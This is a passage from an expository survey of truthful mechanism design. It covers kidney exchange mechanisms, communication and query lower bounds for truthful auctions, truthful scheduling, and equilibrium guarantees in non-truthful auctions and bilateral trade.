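Ashlagi and colleagues also state a lower bound of 4/3 for randomised mechanisms, but their proof supports only 8/7. At least one hospital must expect to miss half a patient. If this is A, it expects 3.5 patients, and they conclude that the mechanism arranges at most 1.5 swaps on average after A hides pairs 5 and 6. This assumes that A still gets 3 patients whenever the mechanism arranges a single swap. But the mechanism can swap 2 with 3, which leaves A with only the 2 patients from its internal swap. It can therefore arrange both swaps with probability 3/4, because 3/4 · 4 + 1/4 · 2 = 3.5, and so average 1.75 swaps against an optimum of 2. *Low-Risk Mechanisms for the Kidney Exchange Game* (Efsandiari and Kortsarz, 2015) accordingly cites the bound as 8/7.

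Considering the two cases together gives a slightly stronger bound. Suppose A expects a patients and B expects b when both report all their pairs, so a + b is at most 6. By the same reasoning, the mechanism can arrange at most a/2 swaps on average after A hides its two pairs, and at most b − 1 after B does. The smaller of these two limits is largest when a = 10/3 and b = 8/3, where both equal 5/3, so the example rules out every ratio below 6/5.

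The mechanism that gave the paper its name, Mix-and-Match, has a ratio of 2 for any number of hospitals:

1. Toss a coin for each hospital to put it in one of two groups.
2. Rule out swaps between different hospitals in the same group.
3. Consider only sets of swaps that include as many internal swaps as possible for every hospital.
4. Among these, choose the set with the most swaps, with a fixed rule for ties.

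To see why the ratio is 2, take an optimal set with j swaps inside hospitals and e between them. Raise the number of internal swaps to the maximum, one at a time. Each step brings two more pairs into internal swaps, so it breaks at most two swaps between hospitals. After k steps there are j + k internal swaps and at least e − 2k others, and the coin tosses rule out half of the others on average. The mechanism can therefore arrange at least

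j + k + (e − 2k)/2 = j + e/2

swaps on average, which is at least half of j + e.

In the example, if the hospitals are in different groups, the mechanism swaps 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, and A gets 3 patients. If A hid pairs 5 and 6, the mechanism would swap only 2 with 3, and A would get 2. The general proof of truthfulness is harder and uses the fact that, with two groups, no loop of possible swaps can pass through an odd number of hospitals. The mechanism remains truthful if everyone knows the groups in advance, so with two hospitals the exchange can put them in different groups. This gives a deterministic mechanism with the best possible ratio of 2. For three or more hospitals, Ashlagi and colleagues conjecture that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a constant ratio.

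The coin tosses expose hospitals to large risks. Suppose two hospitals have 100 pairs each, and each pair can swap only with one pair at the other hospital. Either all 200 patients receive kidneys or none do, with equal probability. Esfandiari and Kortsarz run the mechanism twice and recombine the results into two new sets of swaps, so that the number of a hospital's patients who receive kidneys differs by at most 2 between the sets. They then pick one set at random. Repeating this in several layers preserves the average number of transplants for each hospital and the ratio of 2, and lowers the variance of each hospital's number to just over 2. Each hospital in the example would then almost always get close to 50 transplants. A deterministic version also has a ratio of 2, but a hospital may gain up to 2⌈log₂ m⌉ transplants by hiding pairs, where m is the number of hospitals. With 30 hospitals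 the limit is 10, which could tempt a small hospital to hide pairs.

Efsandiari and Kortsarz report that Caragiannis and colleagues found a randomised truthful mechanism for two hospitals with an approximation ratio of 3/2. This is better than the limit of 2 for deterministic mechanisms, but it does not match the lower bound for randomised ones.

Kidney exchanges can also start a chain with a donor who wants nothing in return. Each patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one, so the surgeries need not be simultaneous and chains can be long. One chain had led to 114 transplants by February 2021. *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (Blum and Gölz, 2021) shows that in the worst case no mechanism can come close to the longest chain while keeping hospitals' gains from hiding pairs small. The paper avoids this problem by adding random compatibilities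 between pairs at different hospitals, so few that only a vanishing share of pairs has one. Its mechanism chooses long chains inside each hospital and uses the random links to join them. With stretches of length s at the ends of two chains and link probability p, there are about ps² possible connections, which means long chains almost always connect.

Hospitals can then gain only a vanishing percentage by hiding pairs or by diverting the chain to their own patients partway through. The resulting chain is nearly as long as the longest chain that stays, on average, for at least s pairs in a row at each hospital it visits. A chain that moves between hospitals more often may be longer, but Blum and Gölz show that trying to match its length would again give hospitals a reason to hide pairs.

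## Lower bounds: what truthful mechanisms cannot achieve

For many auctions, the best known truthful mechanism has a much worse ratio than the best algorithm for honest bidders, but someone may yet find a better mechanism. To prove that requiring truthfulness worsens the ratio, a lower bound must apply to every truthful mechanism and exclude the losses that limits on computation and communication cause even when bidders are honest. Truthfulness alone causes no loss, because VCG reaches OPT when time and communication are unlimited. The table compares the ratios for each requirement alone with what is possible under both. "Polynomial" refers to running time, queries or communication, and ε is any small positive constant.

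| Problem | Honest, polynomial | Truthful, unlimited | Truthful, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing k of m public projects, submodular values | 1.58 | 1 | at least m^(1/2−ε) |
| Auction with submodular bidders and value queries | 1.58 | 1 | at least m^(1/2−ε) |
| Auction with two XOS bidders | 1.333 | 1 | at least 1.341 |
| Auction with three bidders, each subadditive or single-minded (deterministic) | 2 | 1 | at least 2.73 |
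| Auction with gross substitutes, DSIC (deterministic) | 1 | 1 | grows with m |
| Finishing jobs early on n machines (deterministic) | 2 | n | n |

### Choosing public projects

Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008), in *On the hardness of being truthful*, proved the first large gap of this kind. In their problem, which includes electing a committee and designing a network, a community chooses exactly k of m projects, and every resident has a submodular valuation over sets of projects. Adding projects greedily gives a ratio of 1.58 if residents are honest, but no deterministic mechanism that is both truthful and fast can achieve a ratio better than m^(1/2−ε).

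Dobzinski (2010), in *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations*, describes the two steps of this proof. The first is to show that every truthful mechanism for the problem is an affine maximiser, so it optimises exactly over a fixed range. The second is to show that no affine maximiser both runs quickly and approximates the optimal welfare well.

A good approximation ratio requires a range of exponentially many sets. Suppose there are 10,000 projects, the community chooses 100, and a resident wants a random 100 of them, valuing each at 1. A set of 100 projects fixed in advance contains about one project the resident wants, and a range of a few thousand sets would almost certainly include none that is much better. The Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that an exponentially large range contains every combination of some smaller group of projects. For example,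 among any six different subsets of four projects, there are two projects such that some subset contains both, some subset contains neither, and each of the two appears somewhere without the other. The mechanism therefore has to solve a smaller version of the problem exactly, which is itself hard. *Inapproximability of truthful mechanisms via generalizations of the Vapnik--Chervonenkis dimension* extends the lemma to allocations among many bidders and uses it to prove limits for deterministic truthful auctions.

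The first step, proving that every truthful mechanism is an affine maximiser, can fail after a small change to the problem. If the community may choose fewer than k projects, the proof no longer works, even though the problem is no easier for an algorithm because extra projects never hurt anyone. In auctions, many truthful mechanisms are not affine maximisers, and no one has a useful description of them all.

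### Menus too long to search

Dobzinski avoids the need for such a description by studying each bidder's menu, a list of bundles and their prices. The other bidders' reports fix this menu, and a truthful auction must give the bidder their favourite entry. He shows that a good approximation ratio requires an exponentially long menu for some bidder, and that finding the favourite entry can then take exponentially many value queries.

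Suppose each of n bidders independently values each item at 1 with probability 1/n and at almost nothing otherwise. Each bidder wants only about m/n items, but at least about 63% of the items are wanted by someone, so OPT is at least about 0.63m. A bidder's menu depends only on the others' valuations, so its bundles cannot be tailored to that bidder. If menus are short, bidders want roughly one item in n of each large bundle, and welfare is of order m/n. An approximation ratio better than order n therefore requires a menu long enough to contain bundles that match the bidder's wishes by chance.

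Many of these bundles must have the same size and nearly the same price. Dobzinski picks a group of them whose prices differ by at most 1/m⁵, while any larger menu bundle that contains one of them costs at least 1/m³ more. He then gives the bidder a submodular valuation under which one bundle in the group is worth 1/m⁴ more than the others, which all have the same value. The extra value outweighs the price differences within the group, so truthfulness requires the mechanism to find this bundle. A value query about any other bundle reveals only that it is not the right one. An algorithm for honest bidders could skip this search, because choosing the wrong bundle from the group loses only 1/m⁴ of welfare.

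The theorem states that a deterministic truthful mechanism with ratio n/10 needs at least

e^(m/n²) / (10·n²·m⁶)

value queries. With a million items and 50 bidders, a ratio of 5 requires more than 10¹³³ queries. The bound weakens quickly as the number of bidders grows, and for 100 bidders and a ratio of 10 it is only about 270 queries.

The argument depends on the auctioneer searching for the special bundle. Bidders who know their own valuations could find it themselves if they saw the menu. Posted-price mechanisms let them do this through demand queries, which is how the mechanism by Rubinstein and Singla achieves a ratio of order loglog m for XOS bidders, and therefore for submodular ones. Ruling out mechanisms with demand queries requires a limit on communication.

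### Counting menus

In 2016, Dobzinski proposed measuring a truthful mechanism by its taxation complexity, the logarithm of the number of different menus that a bidder can face as the others' valuations vary. In a second-price auction for one item with whole-number bids from 0 to 1,023, a bidder can face 1,024 different prices, so the taxation complexity is 10 bits. The first buyer in a posted-price sale with fixed prices always faces the same menu, so for this buyer it is 0. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the class of valuations is rich enough, a truthful mechanism needs at least as much communication, up to a polynomial, as learning one bidder's menu. One can therefore prove a lower bound by showing that every good mechanism has menus that are hard to learn, without knowing anything else about how it works.

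Suppose that a truthful mechanism for two bidders always sells every item, and leave ties aside. Each bidder's valuation fixes the menu that the other faces. If we replace bidder 2's valuation with another that creates the same menu for bidder 1, then bidder 1 still picks the same bundle, so bidder 2 still gets the rest. We can then replace bidder 1's valuation in the same way. The two menus therefore determine the whole allocation. If the bidders simultaneously name the menus they create for each other, a referee can work out who gets what. So if the mechanism uses little communication over many rounds, a single-round protocol can achieve the same welfare. To rule out such a mechanism, it is enough to show that every single-round protocol does badly.

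Assadi, Khandeparkar, Saxena and Weinberg used this route in 2020 to prove the first communication-based separation between truthful mechanisms and protocols for honest bidders. For two honest XOS bidders, a protocol with polynomial communication achieves 3/4 of OPT, a ratio of 1.333. They proved that no truthful mechanism with polynomial communication achieves more than 3/4 − 1/240, so its ratio is at least about 1.341. The gap is tiny, but previously it was not known whether truthful mechanisms could do equally well.

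The result does not extend to more bidders. With three XOS bidders, even a protocol that assumes honest bidders has a ratio of at least 27/19 ≈ 1.42, which already implies a lower bound of 1.341 for truthful mechanisms. Strengthening the two-bidder bound cannot help either, because a single-round protocol for two XOS bidders achieves 32/23 ≈ 1.39, which is below 27/19.

Ron and colleagues found the first separation for three bidders by working with menus directly. Two of their bidders are subadditive and the third is single-minded. If the best split of the items between the two subadditive bidders is worth 100, finding a split worth much more than 50 takes exponential communication. The mechanism must set a price, say 37, for the bundle S that the third bidder wants, and the communication may not reveal whether the items outside S are worth 0 or 100 to the other two.

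- If the third bidder's value is just above 37, they buy S. The remaining items may be worthless, so welfare is 37 while OPT is 100, a ratio of 2.70.
- If the value is just below 37, they buy nothing. The other two get about 50, but OPT may be 137, a ratio of 2.74.

A higher price makes the second case worse, and a lower price the first. The best compromise is a price of 36.6, where both ratios are 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73. If the auctioneer knew S, the subadditive bidders could easily tell the auctioneer what the other items are worth to them. The full proof therefore uses so many possible bundles S that learning a menu with suitable prices for all of them takes exponential communication. With three honest bidders, a ratio of 2 is achievable.

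The separation holds for up to order log m bidders, because an honest protocol can then try every way of serving the single-minded bidders. Qiu and colleagues proved that it disappears when there are many more bidders, because the ratio for honest protocols rises to 3, even though single-minded bidders can describe their valuations briefly. A simpler version of the construction, with XOS bidders, shows why. The items form a grid. Each XOS bidder wants items in their own row and is satisfied with any of a huge private list of small sets of columns. Each single-minded bidder wants one complete column. Nearly all bidders can be satisfied only if the XOS bidders all use the same few columns, and finding a set of columns that appears on every list takes exponential communication.

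For the standard classes with many bidders, the main open question is whether deterministic truthful mechanisms with polynomial communication can match protocols that assume honest bidders. The best known such mechanisms are worse by a factor of nearly √m. Ron and colleagues report that most researchers expect a stronger impossibility proof, rather than a better mechanism, to settle the question.

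### Rivals who react to a first message

Far stronger bounds hold if honesty must be the best strategy against any behaviour (DSIC), including behaviour that matches no valuation. The first section gave an example, a spoken second-price auction in which one bidder bids 0 if the other says exactly 7 and 100 otherwise. Qiu builds on earlier work by Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrák that shows how much such threats limit what truthful mechanisms can achieve.

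Suppose Alice's first message can be X or Y, and Bob speaks later. Bob may plan to reply in a way that helps Alice if she sends X and hurts her if she sends Y. If she should send Y given her valuation, she would then do better to lie and send X. To prevent this, a mechanism can guarantee her a good outcome after Y whatever Bob does, or make Bob commit himself before he hears her message. Either way, later messages can hardly respond to earlier ones, even though allowing such responses is the reason for having several rounds.

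Qiu turns this into a proof that a good DSIC mechanism yields a good single-round protocol. He adds a special outcome, such as winning one very valuable item, whose value to each bidder varies in small steps. Once one bidder's first message depends on their value for this outcome, every other bidder's must too. Otherwise, a bidder whose first message revealed nothing about this value could still threaten the first bidder by playing as if the outcome were worth little after one message from the first bidder and a great deal after another. Once every bidder has committed in this way, DSIC requires that a bidder with a high value for a bundle be sure of a large part of that value, whatever the others do next. A referee who sees only the first messages can then work out which bidders have such guarantees and give them the items.

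A single round is not enough for a good approximation in the auctions that Qiu constructs. He divides the bidders into groups, each with its own set of valuable items. Every bidder has a list of 2^γ possible bundles and values only some of them highly. In each group, exactly one bidder has a high value for the bundle that matters, but nobody in the group can tell which bundle on the list that is. A message much shorter than the list is unlikely to cover that bundle, so the referee can do little better than guess, and the approximation ratio is on the order of the group size. Narrower classes of valuations allow only smaller groups, which gives weaker bounds.

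The bounds apply to deterministic DSIC mechanisms that are IR, make no positive transfers and use at most 2^γ bits of communication. The examples in the table ignore constant factors and assume a million items and γ = 20, which allows about a million bits.

| Valuations | Best possible DSIC ratio is at least of order | Example | Best known ratio if plain truthfulness is enough | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
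| General | m/γ | 50,000 | m/γ | 50,000 |
| XOS | (m/γ)^(1/5) | 8.7 | √(m/γ) | 224 |
| Gross substitutes | (m/γ)^(1/7) | 4.7 | 1 | 1 |

The bound for general valuations is tight because Qiu and Weinberg's chunk mechanism achieves it and is DSIC. The XOS bound also holds for subadditive bidders, since every XOS valuation is subadditive. Likewise, the gross-substitutes bound holds for submodular bidders, since every gross-substitutes valuation is submodular.

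The last row shows most clearly what is lost under the stronger notion. With gross substitutes, VCG is exact and needs only polynomial communication. But finding the allocation takes several rounds, and a bidder who expects rivals to react strangely to their messages may have a reason to lie. A single round would remove that reason, but the reports could be exponentially long. Qiu's theorem shows that no compromise between these two approaches keeps the approximation ratio constant.

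The theorem's proof rules out ratios below 1/800 of the group size, so for gross substitutes the bound is nontrivial only in very large auctions, where m/γ exceeds about 2·10²⁰. For subadditive bidders, a single-round protocol achieves a ratio of order m^(1/3), so no proof of this type can give a lower bound of order √m for DSIC mechanisms.

### What randomisation escapes

Dobzinski's bound for submodular bidders also covers universally truthful mechanisms. Such a mechanism is a lottery over deterministic truthful ones, so if it does well on average, at least one of them must do well on a reasonable fraction of any fixed collection of profiles. He proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can do this without exponentially many value queries. This reasoning fails for mechanisms that are only truthful in expectation, because they need not be lotteries over truthful mechanisms. For these,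 he proved a bound of m^(1/2−ε) only for the problem in which a community must choose exactly k public projects. This was the first limit on polynomial truthful-in-expectation mechanisms in any setting. According to Ron and colleagues, later work established a bound of √m, up to logarithmic factors, for randomised truthful polynomial-time mechanisms with submodular bidders.

Once bidders answer demand queries and only communication is limited, little is left:

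- With general valuations there is no gap, since a universally truthful mechanism matches the √m of honest bidders.
- For two XOS bidders, a communication bound by Assadi and colleagues covers universally truthful mechanisms.
- For two bidders and universally DSIC mechanisms, Qiu proved that a ratio of 1.0001 requires exponential communication. This holds even in a subclass of gross substitutes, where each item has a fixed value but only certain combinations are useful, such as at most one item of each colour.

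The best possible ratio for two submodular bidders under universal DSIC therefore lies between 1.0001 and Qiu's upper bound of 1.618. For many XOS or submodular bidders, no one has ruled out a universally truthful mechanism with a constant ratio. The best known ratio is of order loglog m, which Rubinstein and Singla achieved in October 2026.

### Finishing the last job early

If the goal is not welfare, truthfulness can lead to worse outcomes even with unlimited computation. Suppose n machines share a set of jobs, each machine privately knows how long it would take for each job, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. VCG minimises total working time instead, so if machine 1 needs an hour for each of n jobs and the others need slightly longer, it gives machine 1 all of them and takes n hours instead of about one. Nisan and Ronen conjectured in 1999 that no deterministic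 truthful mechanism has a ratio below n, and Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved it in 2023. Two papers from November 2026, *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) and *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, both prove that randomisation at most halves this, since no mechanism that is truthful in expectation has a ratio below (n + 1)/2. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives a mechanism that achieves exactly this ratio for seven or more machines, and an example that shows where the ratio comes from. Machine 1 has one job that only it can do, and it shares one other job with each of the remaining machines. All jobs take an hour. The best schedule gives machine 1 only its own job and takes one hour. But both machines that can do a shared job need the same time for it, and the proof shows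 that a truthful mechanism with a finite ratio gains essentially nothing by letting one job's assignment depend on the others. Machine 1 therefore gets half of the shared jobs on average and works for 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours.

### Giving up truthfulness

A designer can also let bidders offer less than their true values, and then prove a guarantee that holds in every equilibrium, where no bidder gains by changing strategy alone. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) reviews such guarantees for auctions in which winners pay what they bid.

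The proofs rest on a trade-off for each bidder. Let θ be the lowest bid that would win, which is uncertain because the bidder does not know the others' bids, and let q be the probability that θ is at most half the bidder's value v. Bidding v/2 would gain q·v/2 on average, so the bidder's equilibrium utility u is at least this much. The average of θ is at least (1 − q)·v/2. Therefore

u + E[θ] ≥ v/2

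In a first-price auction for one item, if a high-value bidder gains little in equilibrium, the competing bids must be high, and so revenue is high. Welfare is the sum of the bidders' utilities and revenue, so it cannot be low whether that bidder gains much or little. The simplest version of this argument guarantees 1/2 of the optimal welfare. A sharper version guarantees 1 − 1/e, so the optimal welfare is at most about 1.58 times the welfare of any equilibrium.

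With single-minded bidders, the choice of winners matters more than the price rule. Suppose 100 items are for sale, 100 small bidders each value a different item at 1, and two large bidders each value the whole set at 1. The auctioneer picks the set of bids with the highest total. If the large bidders bid 1 and the small ones bid 0, nobody can gain by changing their bid, because a small bidder would have to outbid a large one on its own. Welfare is 1 and OPT is 100. Under the greedy rule that ranks bids by bid/√|S|, this is no longer an equilibrium. The large bidders score 0.1, so a small bidder can win by bidding 0.11 and gain 0.89.

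More generally, under a greedy rule all losers could raise their bids to just below their thresholds without changing the outcome. Since greedy has a ratio of √m, the thresholds of any compatible group sum to at most √m times the revenue. Every equilibrium therefore has a ratio of at most 1.58·√m, or 15.8 in the example. With threshold payments, the same greedy rule achieves a better ratio of √m, and bidders don't need to predict their rivals' bids. Exact optimisation, which VCG requires, has a ratio of m here, even in equilibria where all bidders know each other's bids.

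Dropping truthfulness can help much more when one mechanism must work for every value distribution. By the revelation principle, a truthful mechanism can copy any equilibrium by playing the participants' strategies for them. But these strategies depend on what participants know about each other, so a designer who does not know the distributions cannot copy them. Hartline defines the revelation gap as the share of the best possible guarantee lost by using only truthful mechanisms.

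In trade between one seller and one buyer, no truthful, IR mechanism without a deficit can guarantee any positive share of the gains from trade for all distributions. Suppose one did. It would have to trade with positive probability whenever the buyer's value b exceeds the seller's value s. Let ρ be the lowest such probability, and consider a pair of values at which it occurs. The buyer could claim a value barely above s and still trade with probability at least ρ, at a price of about s. Reporting truthfully must therefore give the buyer a gain of at least ρ(b − s). By the same argument, the seller must gain at least ρ(b − s). Trade at this pair creates only ρ(b − s) in total, so the mechanism would run a deficit.

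A simple mechanism that is not truthful avoids the problem. A coin toss picks one trader, who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other. No mechanism could give the proposer a higher expected gain, so each trader, when chosen, expects at least as much as under the best BIC mechanism for the actual distributions. Since each proposes half the time, the ratio to that mechanism's gains is at most 2. The worst-case ratio to all possible gains from trade is between about 2.2 and 2.7. Neither trader can lose by taking part, and the buyer's payment goes straight to the seller. But the proposer must know the other's distribution to choose a good offer.

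The gap is smaller when an item is sold to bidders who all have the same known budget and whose values are drawn from one distribution that the seller does not know. For a broad family of distributions, the equilibrium of an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins, achieves the highest welfare possible without positive transfers. The best guarantee of any truthful mechanism is between 37% and 99% of that welfare. Because losers also pay, the all-pay auction is not IR in every outcome.
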